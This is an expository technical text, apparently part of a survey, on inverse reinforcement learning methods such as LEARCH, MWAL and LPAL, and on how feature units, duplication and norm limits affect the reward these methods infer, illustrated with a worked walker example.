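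Each new feature also adds a dimension to the set of consistent rewards, and the reward chosen from that set then depends on the type of classifier and the number of rounds as well as on the loss and λ. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises how MMPBoost picks its features. MMPBoost's classifiers use only the example path and the current best path, whereas the paper's own method, FIRL, uses the whole state space when it optimises the reward. A feature that separates two paths well may have unwanted effects in states that neither path visits.

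### LEARCH and the hidden change of norm

*Learning to Search* (2009) introduces a simpler family of methods, LEARCH, which replaces additive updates with multiplicative ones. An ordinary gradient step can be read as a compromise. It minimises a linear approximation of the objective plus a penalty on the squared Euclidean distance from the current weights. If the penalty is instead a form of relative entropy, a measure of difference between positive vectors, the best step multiplies each weight by a factor:

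wⱼ ← wⱼ × exp(−α gⱼ), where gⱼ is the jth entry of the gradient

Switching from additive to multiplicative steps changes which solutions the update favours, even though the objective stays the same. Ratliff and colleagues explain that additive steps tend to produce weights with a small L2 norm, while multiplicative steps quickly raise a few important weights and shrink the rest. They relate this to methods that penalise the L1 norm. Game-theoretic methods for apprenticeship learning also use multiplicative updates, but for other reasons.

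If A is the walker's only rival and the required margin is 100, the smallest weights that meet it are (30, 10) under L2 and (33.3, 0) under L1. Multiplicative updates that start from (1, 1) and move in small steps reach the margin at about (32.3, 3.2), much closer to the L1 answer. If the required margin is 4 or less, the starting weights already satisfy it and the answer stays at (1, 1). The starting point acts as a prior, and the size of the loss determines how far the weights move from it. The scale of the loss therefore matters even without slack, unlike in hard-margin MMP.

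LEARCH applies the exponential to the whole cost function, not to individual weights. In its simplest, log-linear form, the cost of a cell is exp(w·φ). This keeps costs positive, as A* requires, and gives them a much wider range. If one extra unit of a feature doubles the cost, three extra units multiply it by eight. Ratliff and colleagues consider this a natural prior for robots, since some terrain is many times worse than other terrain. But the cost is no longer a weighted sum of features, so feature expectations no longer determine a policy's value. LEARCH also drops the explicit L2 penalty and limits complexity by stopping early and using simple regressors. Its objective therefore contains no norm, but the procedure still strongly favors some of the costs that fit over others.

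On another greyscale image, with blurred copies of it as features, linear MMP again produced little more than shortest paths, while log-linear LEARCH reproduced the expert's behaviour on held-out terrain within six rounds. Ratliff and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of costs. Because the two methods differ in both the form of the cost and the update, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the implicit norm.

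Their other applications show that the loss has to fit the task closely. For choosing a legged robot's next foothold, they used the squared distance from the demonstrated foothold. An earlier, non-exponentiated version had generalised well only with a loss bounded between 0 and 1, and they credit the exponentiated version's wider range of costs for making the simpler squared distance usable. For grasping, they measured the distance between fingertips under the best matching of fingers, because a symmetrical hand can form the same grasp with very different joint settings. A loss based on joint settings would have required a large margin between two grasps with identical features, which no reward based on those features can provide.

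LEARCH was also used more in the field than the methods described so far. From 2007 it was the default way to turn overhead data into cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, which drove more than 600 monitored kilometres using those maps. On held-out paths drawn by a team member, a learned map had an average loss of 0.551, compared with 0.675 for a hand-engineered one.

### Behaviour without a true reward

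Ratliff and colleagues argue in the 2006 paper that matching feature expectations assumes too much. It suits an agent that acts almost optimally in the modelled MDP and whose feature expectations the learner can nearly match. This is a strong condition, because a policy that matches them is then near-optimal for every reward linear in the features at once. *Learning to Search* adds that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrator's feature counts, so the learner has to choose among infinitely many random mixtures of policies that match them, and these can behave very differently.

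The objection is strongest for human demonstrations. Someone who draws a path on a satellite photograph may use information that the features omit, or may leave more room around obstacles than would be optimal under any cost function. The objection is weaker when the expert acts in the modelled MDP, which is the case Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers. Some mixture of policies then always matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, whether or not the expert is optimal.

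MMP, by contrast, is designed to reproduce behaviour, not to identify a true reward. It uses the MDP only to structure its predictions. One application of MMPBoost shows why this can be the right approach. Ratliff and colleagues used a slow footstep planner for walking robots as the expert, and trained a fast two-dimensional planner to reproduce the paths of the robot's body. The expert's true costs were known, but they applied to individual footsteps and had no exact equivalent on the two-dimensional map. The learned costs only had to guide the footstep planner's search, and with them it examined far fewer candidate steps.

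Even so, MMP's weights serve as a reward whenever a planner uses them on a new map. In the paper on subgradient methods, Ratliff and colleagues bound the expected loss on new examples by the average training error plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, provided the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. This statistical guarantee covers a robot trained on many stretches of similar country, but not the walker, who only ever chose among A, B, C and E. His inferred preference between X and Y depends on the losses until someone observes him making a choice of that kind.

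## Multiplicative weights and the game against a worst-case reward

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert under any reward, but such a learner also can't do much better. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) keeps the lower bound and drops the upper one. Its learner tries to beat the expert by as much as possible under whichever reward is least favourable to the learner. The method assumes that the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight, and so can define the features so that more of one never lowers the reward. The weights then lie on the simplex, meaning they are non-negative and sum to one.

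### The game and its two readings

The method is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights w. The learner receives the amount by which the mixture beats the expert, so the value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of (min over w on the simplex of w·(μ(ψ) − μE))

These are the learner's gains over the walker on each feature:

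| Route | A | B | C | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shade | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Quiet | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

For any mixture the learner picks, the opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature with the smaller gain. E guarantees the learner a gain of 0. No mixture guarantees more, because the two gains add up to −4, −1, −1 and 0 on the four routes, so their sum is at most 0 for any mixture and the smaller gain cannot be positive. The value of the game is therefore zero.

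Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value is the same if the opponent commits to weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and can do at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative. For fixed weights, the most the learner can gain over the expert is the expert's shortfall from the best policy. The opponent therefore chooses the reward under which the expert is closest to optimal, and v* is the expert's shortfall under that reward.

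Every reward on the simplex that makes the expert optimal gives a shortfall of zero, so all such rewards do equally well. For the walker, these are the rewards that put between 1/3 and 2/3 of the weight on shade. The all-shade route X beats the all-quiet route Y when shade's weight is above 5/9, which lies within this range, so the game doesn't determine which route in the test pair is better. Junca and Leiva prove more generally that when the expert is optimal, the cost functions that solve the game are exactly those that explain the expert's behaviour. The choice among them is therefore arbitrary without a further criterion.

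The tie arises because the rivals include the walker's own policy, E, as they did in the last round of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin search, which also ended in a tie. Without E, the opponent would maximise the expert's smallest margin using non-negative weights under an L1 limit, and the only solution would be (0.5, 0.5).

### The MWAL update

A table of this game for a real problem would need a column for every deterministic policy, so Syed and Schapire use an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that never writes the table down. They call the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It runs for a fixed number of rounds T:

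1. Give each of the k features the weight 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Score each feature i by gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μEᵢ) + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return a mixture that gives each round's policy the probability 1/T.

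Because β is below 1, a high score shrinks a feature's weight more than a low score does. Weight therefore shifts to the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert.

The guarantee follows from two facts. In every round the learner plays the best policy for the current weights, so its gain under those weights is at least v*. The multiplicative update, for its part, keeps the average of these gains close to what the opponent would have achieved by betting on the single worst feature throughout, with an error that shrinks like √(ln k / T). The mixture's average gain on its worst feature is therefore at least v* minus that error. With high probability, the mixture's value under the true reward is at least the expert's value plus v* − ε, provided that

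T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

where ε′ is a third of ε if planning is exact and the features can express the true reward.

MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound for the projection algorithm grows with k ln k. Going from 64 features to 128 raises the MWAL bound by a sixth and more than doubles the projection algorithm's. The theorem's bound on the number of expert trajectories also loses its factor of k. For the earlier example of 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of a feature's largest total, it is about 14,000 trajectories instead of about 100,000. Syed and Schapire believe that this reduction in trajectories comes from their analysis and would apply to the projection algorithm too.

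### Does the update prefer equal weights?

For the walker, MWAL starts with weights (0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, E is worth 3, B and C are worth 2.5, and A is worth 1. The planner picks E, whose gain over the walker is zero on both features. Both weights shrink by the same factor and rescaling restores them to (0.5, 0.5), so nothing changes in later rounds. The inferred reward ranks Y above X by 2.5 to 2.

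This answer came only from the starting point. If the search had started at (0.6, 0.4), it would have stayed there, and X would have scored higher than Y, 2.4 to 2. The algorithm returns any starting weights, equal or not, unchanged if they are already consistent with the expert's behaviour.

When equal weights are not consistent, the update moves the weights only until they become consistent. Suppose the walker had chosen B, which requires a weight of at least 2/3 on shade. MWAL starts at (0.5, 0.5) and picks E, which has less shade and more quiet than B, so the update shifts weight from quiet to shade. With T = 100, each round raises the ratio of shade to quiet by about 2%. After 34 rounds the ratio passes 2, B becomes the best route, and the weights stop at about (0.67, 0.33). With two features and small steps, the search always stops just inside the nearest end of the consistent range.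 With more features, rivals from early rounds still affect the weights, as route A did in the projection search, so the result need not be the consistent reward closest to equal weights.

The preference for equal weights therefore depends on which features the designer lists. Suppose the designer records shade twice, once as tree cover and once as shadow on the pavement, with identical readings. Each feature then starts with a weight of 1/3, so shade as a whole counts twice as much as quiet. Although the walker's behaviour and the streets haven't changed, the search now starts at one end of the range of weights consistent with that behaviour, where E and B tie and X beats Y by 2.67 to 1.67.

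### The last weights and the averaged weights

The proof in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) shows that the weights averaged over all rounds are nearly optimal for the opponent, so the expert comes nearly as close to optimal under them as under any reward on the simplex. There is no such guarantee for the weights in the last round.

For the walker who chose B, however, the last weights are the better answer because they make B the best route. The average, about (0.64, 0.36), also includes the 34 rounds before the weights became consistent. Under that reward E is worth 3.00 and B 2.92, which contradicts the demonstration. After 10,000 rounds the average is (0.664, 0.336), and E still beats B by slightly less than 0.01.

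The comparison can reverse when the expert isn't optimal. A walker with totals of (3, 2) gets as much shade as E offers but less quiet, so no nonzero reward makes him optimal while E is available. He comes closest under the weights (2/3, 1/3), where he falls short by 1/3, so here the game picks out a single reward. MWAL's weights move towards it but never settle there. The planner picks E when the weight on shade is below 2/3, which pushes that weight up, and B when it is above 2/3, which pushes it down twice as far. In the long run the planner picks E twice for every B. That mixture beats the walker by 1/3 on each feature, but the last policy could be B, which gives one unit less quiet than the walker gets.

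Syed gives a condition under which the last policy is good enough by itself. The condition uses the lexicographic optimum, a stricter notion of the best mixture. This optimum maximises the smallest gain over the expert, then the second smallest without lowering the first, and so on. If all the gains at that optimum are different, the last policy beats the expert by at least v* once T is large enough. The walker with totals of (3, 2) doesn't meet the condition, because both gains are 1/3.

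### Improving on a weak expert

The sign assumption helps when the expert does badly on everything. Suppose the walker takes A three times in seven, and B and E twice each, for average totals of (2, 2). No nonzero reward makes this behaviour optimal. Feature matching reproduces it, so it also gets (2, 2). MWAL starts with equal weights and picks E, which beats the walker by 1 in shade and 1 in quiet. Because the two gains are equal, the weights don't change, and the learner beats the walker by exactly 1 under every weighting on the simplex.

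We can infer little about this walker from the weights. Any reward that puts between 1/3 and 2/3 on shade leaves him exactly 1 short of optimal, so the opponent has the same range of choices as when he followed E, or as it would with no demonstration at all. When there is no demonstration, Syed and Schapire set μE to zero, which makes the learner maximise its worst feature total, and among the four routes it again chooses E.

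Syed and Schapire tested MWAL and the projection algorithm in a small driving simulator with three features, each defined so that higher values are assumed to be better. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 off the road and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature rises from 1/2 to 1 with speed. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

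| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

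When MWAL learns from the fast expert, it still has collisions because the true reward might depend on speed alone. As Syed explains, any policy that slowed down to avoid a car would then do worse than the expert. So the learner keeps the expert's speed and avoids only the collisions it can avoid without braking.

MWAL's results with the bad expert match its results with no expert on all three measures. The improvement over the bad expert came from what the designer had written into the features, and the demonstration had no visible effect. That is the right outcome if the expert is incompetent. But if he wants to hit cars, like the driver in Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, MWAL's policy does not reflect his wishes, and no weights on the simplex could have expressed them.

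The weak walker faces the same risk. If his true weights are (1/3, −2/3), meaning he dislikes quiet, moving him from (2, 2) to E lowers his value from −0.67 to −1.

### When the designer doesn't know the sign

When the sign of a feature's weight is unknown, Syed and Schapire include the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. If every feature is doubled this way and a feature that is always zero is added, weights on the simplex can express any reward whose weights have an L1 norm of at most 1, which is the same class of rewards as in Abbeel and Ng's theory.

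The drawback is that the learner has to imitate the expert again. If it gets more quiet than the expert, it gets less negated quiet, and the opponent can make the gain negative by putting all the weight on negated quiet. If it gets less quiet, the opponent can do the same with quiet itself. The learner can always guarantee a gain of at least zero, so its best mixture must match the expert's quiet exactly. The game's value is then zero, however much the learner might gain on other features.

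For the walker with totals of (2, 2), negating both features returns the learner to those same totals. If the designer is unsure only about quiet, the learner must keep its quiet total at 2 but can still add shade, as an equal mixture of B and E does with totals of (3.5, 2).

Negated features also change what it means to start with equal weights. With shade, quiet, their negatives and the zero feature all at 1/5, everything cancels, and the first reward is zero for every route. The planner's first choice is then arbitrary, as the initial policy was in Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. For the original walker, who follows E, the consequences depend on that choice:

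| First choice | Later choices | Direction of the final weights | Preferred test route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, then E | about (2, 3) | Y |
| B | C, then E | (1, 1) | Y |
| C | B, then E | (1, 1) | Y |
| E | E | none (zero reward) | tie |

In the last row, the learner imitates the walker perfectly from the first round but infers nothing about him. From A, the projection algorithm ended with a preference for X.

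### One linear program instead of many rounds

For a fixed mixture, the opponent's best reply is always a single feature, so the learner needs to check only k possibilities. Syed, Bowling and Schapire used this in 2008 to replace the rounds with one linear program, LPAL. Its variables are the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state, plus a number y. It maximises y, subject to two sets of constraints:

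- on every feature, the policy's total exceeds the expert's by at least y
- the frequencies balance, so that visits to a state equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from other visits

The largest possible y is v*, and the frequencies give a single policy, with no mixture to convert.

The reward weights are the program's dual variables. Each one measures how much y would rise if the expert's total on that feature were slightly lower. For the walker, every consistent reward on the simplex is a valid set of dual variables, so the reward returned depends on the solver. When the program's variables are the shares of the four routes, a solver that stops at corners returns (2/3, 1/3) or (1/3, 2/3), which disagree about X and Y. An interior-point solver moves toward the middle of the solution set and ends near (0.51, 0.49).

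Syed measured how long each method took on gridworlds to reach 95% of an optimal expert's value. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, LPAL took about 589 seconds and MWAL about 1,874. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL 2,321. But LPAL needs an explicit model of the environment, while MWAL can call any reinforcement learning method in each round.

The ranking reversed when the experts were weak. Syed built three driving experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies by their average value over 10,000 random weightings.

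| Expert is optimal for | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

(These weightings can't have summed to one, since no policy could then average more than 6.67, but the comparison within each row still holds.)

Both methods have the same guarantee, which here is only that they match the expert's own value. The expert is already optimal on one feature, so no policy can do better on it. This makes v* zero and the expert's own behaviour a valid solution to the linear program. Improving the other two features would not raise the program's objective. MWAL gives them positive weight in every round, so its planner improves them whenever it can without doing worse on the first. Syed speculates that MWAL's tendency towards the lexicographic optimum explains the difference.

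### Each method as a set of allowed rewards

Ho and colleagues put these methods into one framework, in which the set of reward functions that might be true is chosen separately from the search procedure. Each method looks for the policy whose worst shortfall against the expert over that set is smallest. Abbeel and Ng allow every weight vector in the L2 ball, while MWAL and LPAL allow only those in the simplex.

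The framework explains which methods imitate. The L2 ball contains the negative of every reward in it, so any difference from the expert counts against the learner under one reward or its negative. Simplex weights have no negatives on the simplex, which leaves room to improve. For the walker with totals of (2, 2), the allowed set alone determines what the learner does:

| Allowed weights | Learner's totals | Guaranteed gain |
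| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 ball | (2, 2) | 0 |
| L1 ball | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Simplex | (3, 3) | 1 |
| Simplex, with at least 0.7 on shade | (4, 1) | 1.1 |

A smaller set of possible rewards gives a larger guarantee, but the guarantee covers fewer rewards. In the last row, the learner chooses B because the designer is confident about shade. If the walker cared only about quiet, B would be worse for him than his own behaviour.

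Ho and colleagues use the framework to adjust a policy's parameters directly, without inferring a reward. At each step, their algorithms find the allowed reward under which the current policy compares worst with the expert, then improve the policy slightly under that reward. Each reward is used only to train the policy in that step.

### Smaller steps for both players

MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm both have the practical drawback of requiring an optimal policy for a new reward in each round. In MWAL, the learner switches to its best reply each round while the weights change gradually. The projection algorithm instead sets the weights to the worst case for the current mixture of policies and changes the mixture gradually.

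Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, update both the policy and the costs gradually with mirror descent, a family of methods that includes ordinary gradient steps and LEARCH's multiplicative ones. They use multiplicative steps for the policy and additive steps for the costs, though they say other choices would work for the costs. As with LEARCH, this choice can affect which of several equally good rewards the search reaches.

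The learner in Shani and colleagues' method also has to learn the environment's dynamics while it acts. Syed and Schapire had sketched a cautious solution to this problem, which estimates transitions only where the expert went often and treats everything else as leading to a dead state. Shani and colleagues instead add a bonus for unexplored actions, since the learner may need to find its way back after straying from the expert's path. Over K episodes, the learner's total shortfall against the expert under the worst allowed cost has two terms. One grows in proportion to √K, and the other grows linearly with K but shrinks with more expert trajectories.

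Junca and Leiva also use mirror descent on both sides, but they choose among consistent rewards using a prior guess at the costs, whose influence grows with a parameter α. In one experiment, an expert ran a warehouse as if ordering cost 5 per unit, storage cost 8 and the sale price was 15. The true values were 3, 0.5 and 15, and the prior guess was 4, 2 and 14. With α at 0.1, the method inferred 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The ordering cost moved from the prior towards the true value, but the storage cost moved away from it, towards the expert's mistaken 8. The learned policy still matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

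Junca and Leiva also compared two allowed sets with α at zero, the simplex over the three cost components and a box that limits each state–action cost separately. The costs settled faster on the simplex, but the box gave better policies with larger warehouses. They tentatively suggest that this is because the box can absorb sampling errors more flexibly.

### Candidate rewards as features

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, apply the same idea to the training of language models on example answers. A question may have millions of correct answers, and the training data show one of them. Joshi and colleagues assume that the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known finite list, and give each candidate rule a weight, as MWAL does with features. The learner gives the answer that the largest total weight of candidates accepts.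 It then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, but never finds out whether its own was correct. The weights change as follows:

- A candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer drops to zero.
- A candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's doubles.
- All other candidates keep their weight.

Candidates that accept only the demonstrator's answer double in weight, and those that accept only the learner's drop to zero. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the weight removed is at least as large as the weight added, and the total never rises. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which can't exceed the total. With 1,000 candidates, the learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces.

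A softer version of the update still works when demonstrators are imperfect. When the demonstrator is always correct, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Syed and Schapire's analysis. The method isn't yet practical for language models because its running time grows with the number of candidates, which is exponential in the number of reward model parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable approximation as an open problem.

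They say the weighted reward serves to distinguish the demonstrator from the current policy, and is neither the true reward nor one that explains the demonstrator. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If the demonstrator always answers 0, neither rule ever rejects a demonstration, so both keep their initial weights. The learner still answers 0 every time, because both rules accept it, and never makes a mistake. Maximum likelihood training over all policies consistent with either rule can fail on the same data, because it may settle on the rule that accepts both answers and then answer 1 to questions it has not seen.

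## How feature scaling changes the chosen reward

MWAL starts with equal weights on shade and quiet, but the effect of those weights depends on the units of each feature. If a new meter halves every shade reading, a weight of 0.5 on shade gives the agent half as much reward for standing under the same tree. The effect of norm limits and tolerances on feature expectations also depends on the units. Changing the units doesn't change the walker, the streets or the set of rewards that a weighted sum can express, but it may change which of those rewards the algorithm returns.

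### The limit in the original units

Suppose the designer multiplies feature i by a positive number cᵢ. To express the same reward as before, the weight on that feature has to become wᵢ/cᵢ. A limit of 1 on the new weights therefore amounts to the following limits on the original ones:

- L1: Σ |wᵢ|/cᵢ ≤ 1
- L2: Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ² ≤ 1
- L∞: |wᵢ| ≤ cᵢ for every feature

Rescaling the features by different factors turns the L2 disc of allowed weights into an ellipse, stretches the L1 diamond along its axes, and turns the L∞ square into a rectangle. A feature with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the reward, so it uses up more of the limit on the norm.

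With one rival, the difference vector has entries cᵢdᵢ in the new units. An L2 limit makes the new weights proportional to those entries. Converting back to the original units multiplies each weight by cᵢ again, so wᵢ is proportional to cᵢ²dᵢ. An L1 limit puts all the weight on the feature with the largest cᵢ|dᵢ|. An L∞ limit sets each new weight to plus or minus 1, so wᵢ is cᵢ times the sign of dᵢ.

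These are the results against route A, whose difference vector is (3, 1), with all directions converted back to the original units:

| Shade readings | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| divided by 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| divided by 4 | (0, 1) | (3, 16) | (1, 4) |

The L1 answer puts all its weight on shade until the divisor passes 3, then puts it all on quiet. The ratio of the shade weight to the quiet weight changes in proportion to the units under L∞, and with their square under L2. Halving the shade readings makes the L2 reward favour the all-quiet route Y over the all-shade route X by 20 to 12, whereas before it favoured X by 12 to 5. An L2 or L∞ limit can return any direction in which both weights are positive, including every consistent one, if the units are chosen to suit.

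### Abbeel and Ng's searches with shade halved

In the original units, both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms started from A, found B, C and E in turn, and ended with the rewards (1, 1) for max-margin and (5, 3) for projection. With shade halved, A falls short of E by 1.5 in shade and 1 in quiet, and both algorithms use these differences as their first weights. These weights are equivalent to (3, 4) in the original units, which makes E worth 21, C 19, B 16 and A 8. Reinforcement learning therefore returns E immediately, without finding B or C, and both algorithms stop at the next check with (3, 4) as their last non-zero reward. Both now rank Y above X, whereas projection ranked X first in the original units.

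Abbeel and Ng's requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 doesn't determine their units, because shade readings that run from 0 to 1 still meet it when halved.

The max-margin result doesn't move steadily in one direction as the readings shrink. If the designer divides shade by k, the first reward is (3, k²) in the original units, and the next step depends on whether E is the best route under that reward.

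| Shade divided by | Last non-zero max-margin reward | Preferred test route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.22 | (1, 1) | Y |
| 1.22 to 1.55 | (3, k²), such as (3, 1.69) at k = 1.3 | X |
| 1.55 to 2.45 | (3, k²), such as (3, 4) at k = 2 | Y |
| more than 2.45 | (1, 1) | Y |

In the two middle bands, the search finds E immediately and keeps its starting reward. Outside those bands, it first finds a rival that beats E, and its list ends up containing both B and C. Doubling shade has a milder effect. The projection version finds the same routes in the same order as in the original units and ends with (59, 41) instead of (5, 3), so it still ranks X first.

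### When the units make no difference

With A, B and C all on the list, the L2 margin gives (1, 1) in any units. The point of the hull nearest the origin always lies strictly between B and C, so both bind and together they fix the direction. The L1 and L∞ limits also give (1, 1) in any units.

Without C on the list, rescaling can change the reward. A and B both bind and give (1, 4) until the designer divides shade by a factor k greater than √12, about 3.46. Beyond that point, shade contributes so little to the difference vectors that A alone is nearest the origin, and the reward becomes (3, k²). At k = 4 it is (3, 16), and as k grows it approaches a reward for quiet alone.

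Maximum margin planning behaves similarly as long as it uses no slack. With losses of 1 on A and B and 4 on C, and λ close to zero, it returns (3, 2) in any units, because B and C determine both weights. With slack, the result depends on the units. At λ = 1 with linear slack, the same losses gave (1, 0) in the original units. They give (2, −3) with shade halved and (8, 3) with shade doubled. All three rewards rank B above the demonstrated route, but the inferred walker strongly dislikes quiet when shade is halved and likes it when shade is doubled.

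A designer can therefore test whether the units matter by rescaling a feature and running the method again. If the reward changes, the listed rivals do not fully determine the weights, and the units affect which weights the method chooses.

### What a tolerance means in other units

If a mixture of policies matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, it still matches them after the features are rescaled. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee at a tolerance of zero, though it can change the rewards tried during the search. In practice the search stops at a positive tolerance, and once a feature's values have shrunk, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a larger mismatch in that feature's original units.

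This is the basis of Neu and Szepesvári's claim that Abbeel and Ng's method needs to know even the correct scales of the features. In their counterexample, the true reward weights two features equally. The learner matches the expert except for a shortfall of ε on feature 1, on which the expert's own total is zero. Now suppose that in the true reward the features count λ₁ and λ₂ times as much as the learner's units imply. The learner's performance divided by the expert's is

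1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × ε/(the expert's total on feature 2)

With ε = 0.1 and an expert total of 10, this ratio is 0.99 when the scales agree and −9 when λ₁/λ₂ is 1,000. It has no lower bound because λ₁/λ₂ can be arbitrarily large.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which covers only true rewards whose weights have an L1 norm of at most 1 in the units the algorithm uses. Multiplying one of the true weights by 1,000 takes the reward far outside that class. The shortfall is at most the Euclidean length of the true weights times the tolerance, so weights 1,000 times longer allow a shortfall 1,000 times larger. Neu and Szepesvári have identified an assumption that is easy to miss. Requiring weights of norm at most 1 limits how much one unit of each feature can be worth, so it isn't a harmless normalisation.

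The same problem arises in the walker example if we divide shade by 10 and set the tolerance to 0.3. Starting from A, max-margin finds C and stops because a mixture of 49% A and 51% C is within 0.25 of the expert in the new units. In the original units, that mixture has almost exactly the walker's quiet but 2.5 units less shade than his 3. If his true weights are (5, 3), the mixture is worth 11.6 to him, while E is worth 24. With the original readings and the same tolerance, max-margin would have continued and found E.

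The counterexample supports only the claim that a guarantee stated as a distance between feature expectations depends on the units of that distance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the result more broadly, saying that Neu and colleagues prove that IRL's accuracy is closely tied to the scaling of correct features. Rewards fixed by binding rivals don't have this scaling problem, and Neu and Szepesvári designed their own method to avoid it.

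Units also matter when no mixture can match the recorded totals. Suppose an observer overestimates both of the walker's totals and records (3.2, 3.2). In the original units, the nearest mixture is E. Doubling shade changes it to 95% E and 5% B, while halving shade changes it to 95% E and 5% C. These policies barely differ, but the residuals serve as reward weights, and when converted back to the original units they point along (2, 1) for doubled shade and (1, 2) for halved shade. These rewards rank X and Y in opposite orders.

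### Rescaling in the multiplicative-weights game

MWAL keeps its starting weights if the expert's behaviour is consistent with them, so for the original walker the units largely decide the inferred reward. Equal weights on the new readings correspond to (c₁, c₂) in the original units. Halving the shade readings makes the starting reward (1, 2), under which E ties with C, and Y scores 10 to X's 4. Halving the quiet readings makes it (2, 1), under which E ties with B, and X scores 8 to Y's 5. A designer can obtain any consistent reward by choosing a scaling between these two, without changing the algorithm or the demonstrations.

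With the weaker walker, whose totals are (2, 2), rescaling changes the policy as well. In the original units MWAL chose E, which beats him by 1 on each feature. Halving the shade readings cuts E's lead in shade to 0.5 and leaves its lead in quiet at 1. Shade is now the learner's worst feature, so it can raise its guarantee by mixing in some of the shadier route B. The best mixture is 80% E and 20% B, which gains 0.6 on each feature in the new units, or 1.2 in shade and 0.6 in quiet in the original units. Before the rescaling, the opponent's optimal reward could be any reward that makes E the best route, but now it is exactly (2, 1).

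Halving the shade readings makes this learner seek more shade, whereas under an L2 limit against A it made shade count for less in the inferred reward. An L2 limit penalises the large weight that a feature with small readings needs. The game maximises the smallest gain, and shrinking a feature's readings makes it more likely to have the smallest gain. MWAL's weights show both effects in turn. They start at (1, 2) in the original units, which undervalues shade, and move towards (2, 1) as the learner keeps gaining least on shade.

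Syed and Schapire assume that features lie between −1 and 1, which leaves the designer as free to shrink a feature as Abbeel and Ng's assumption does. Shrinking a feature also makes its weight change little relative to the others in each round, because small feature values produce small differences from the expert.

### Duplicated features

Listing a feature twice can have the same effect as changing its units. Suppose shade appears as two identical columns with weights u and v. The reward depends on u and v only through their sum, so the method will choose the split that uses the least of the limit on the weights.

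Under L2, splitting the weight evenly gives the smallest norm. Two weights of w₁/2 have squares that add up to w₁²/2, half the square of a single weight w₁, so duplicating shade is equivalent to multiplying its readings by √2. Under L∞, each copy's weight can reach the limit, which doubles the largest possible total weight and is equivalent to multiplying the readings by 2. Under L1, the two absolute values add up to the same amount however the weight is divided, so the duplicate changes nothing. With m copies, the equivalent multipliers are √m for L2, m for L∞ and 1 for L1.

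When A is the only comparison, adding a second shade column changes the L2 direction from (3, 1) to (6, 1) and the L∞ direction from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The L∞ reward then ranks X above Y. Using one shade column and three quiet columns instead would change the L2 direction to (1, 1) and rank Y first.

Near-duplicate features, such as the blurred copies that Ratliff and colleagues added to their terrain features, have much the same effect as exact duplicates but are harder to spot. In the middle of a large uniform field, a feature and its blurred copies have almost the same value, so giving a broad stretch of terrain a particular reward incurs a smaller L2 penalty than giving a narrow detail the same reward. This bias may well be desirable for a robot that plans long routes, but it comes from the designer's choice of features.

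In MWAL, duplicating a feature changes the starting weights, as the example of tree cover and shadows on the pavement showed. It doesn't change the game itself, because the opponent gains nothing by dividing weight between identical features. Rescaling a feature changes both the starting weights and the game.

### Shifted zeros

A designer may also add a constant to a feature, for instance by recording shade relative to an average street. Like a constant added to the reward, this constant cancels from every difference vector when behaviour continues forever, so it doesn't affect the margin methods. It no longer cancels if episodes can end.

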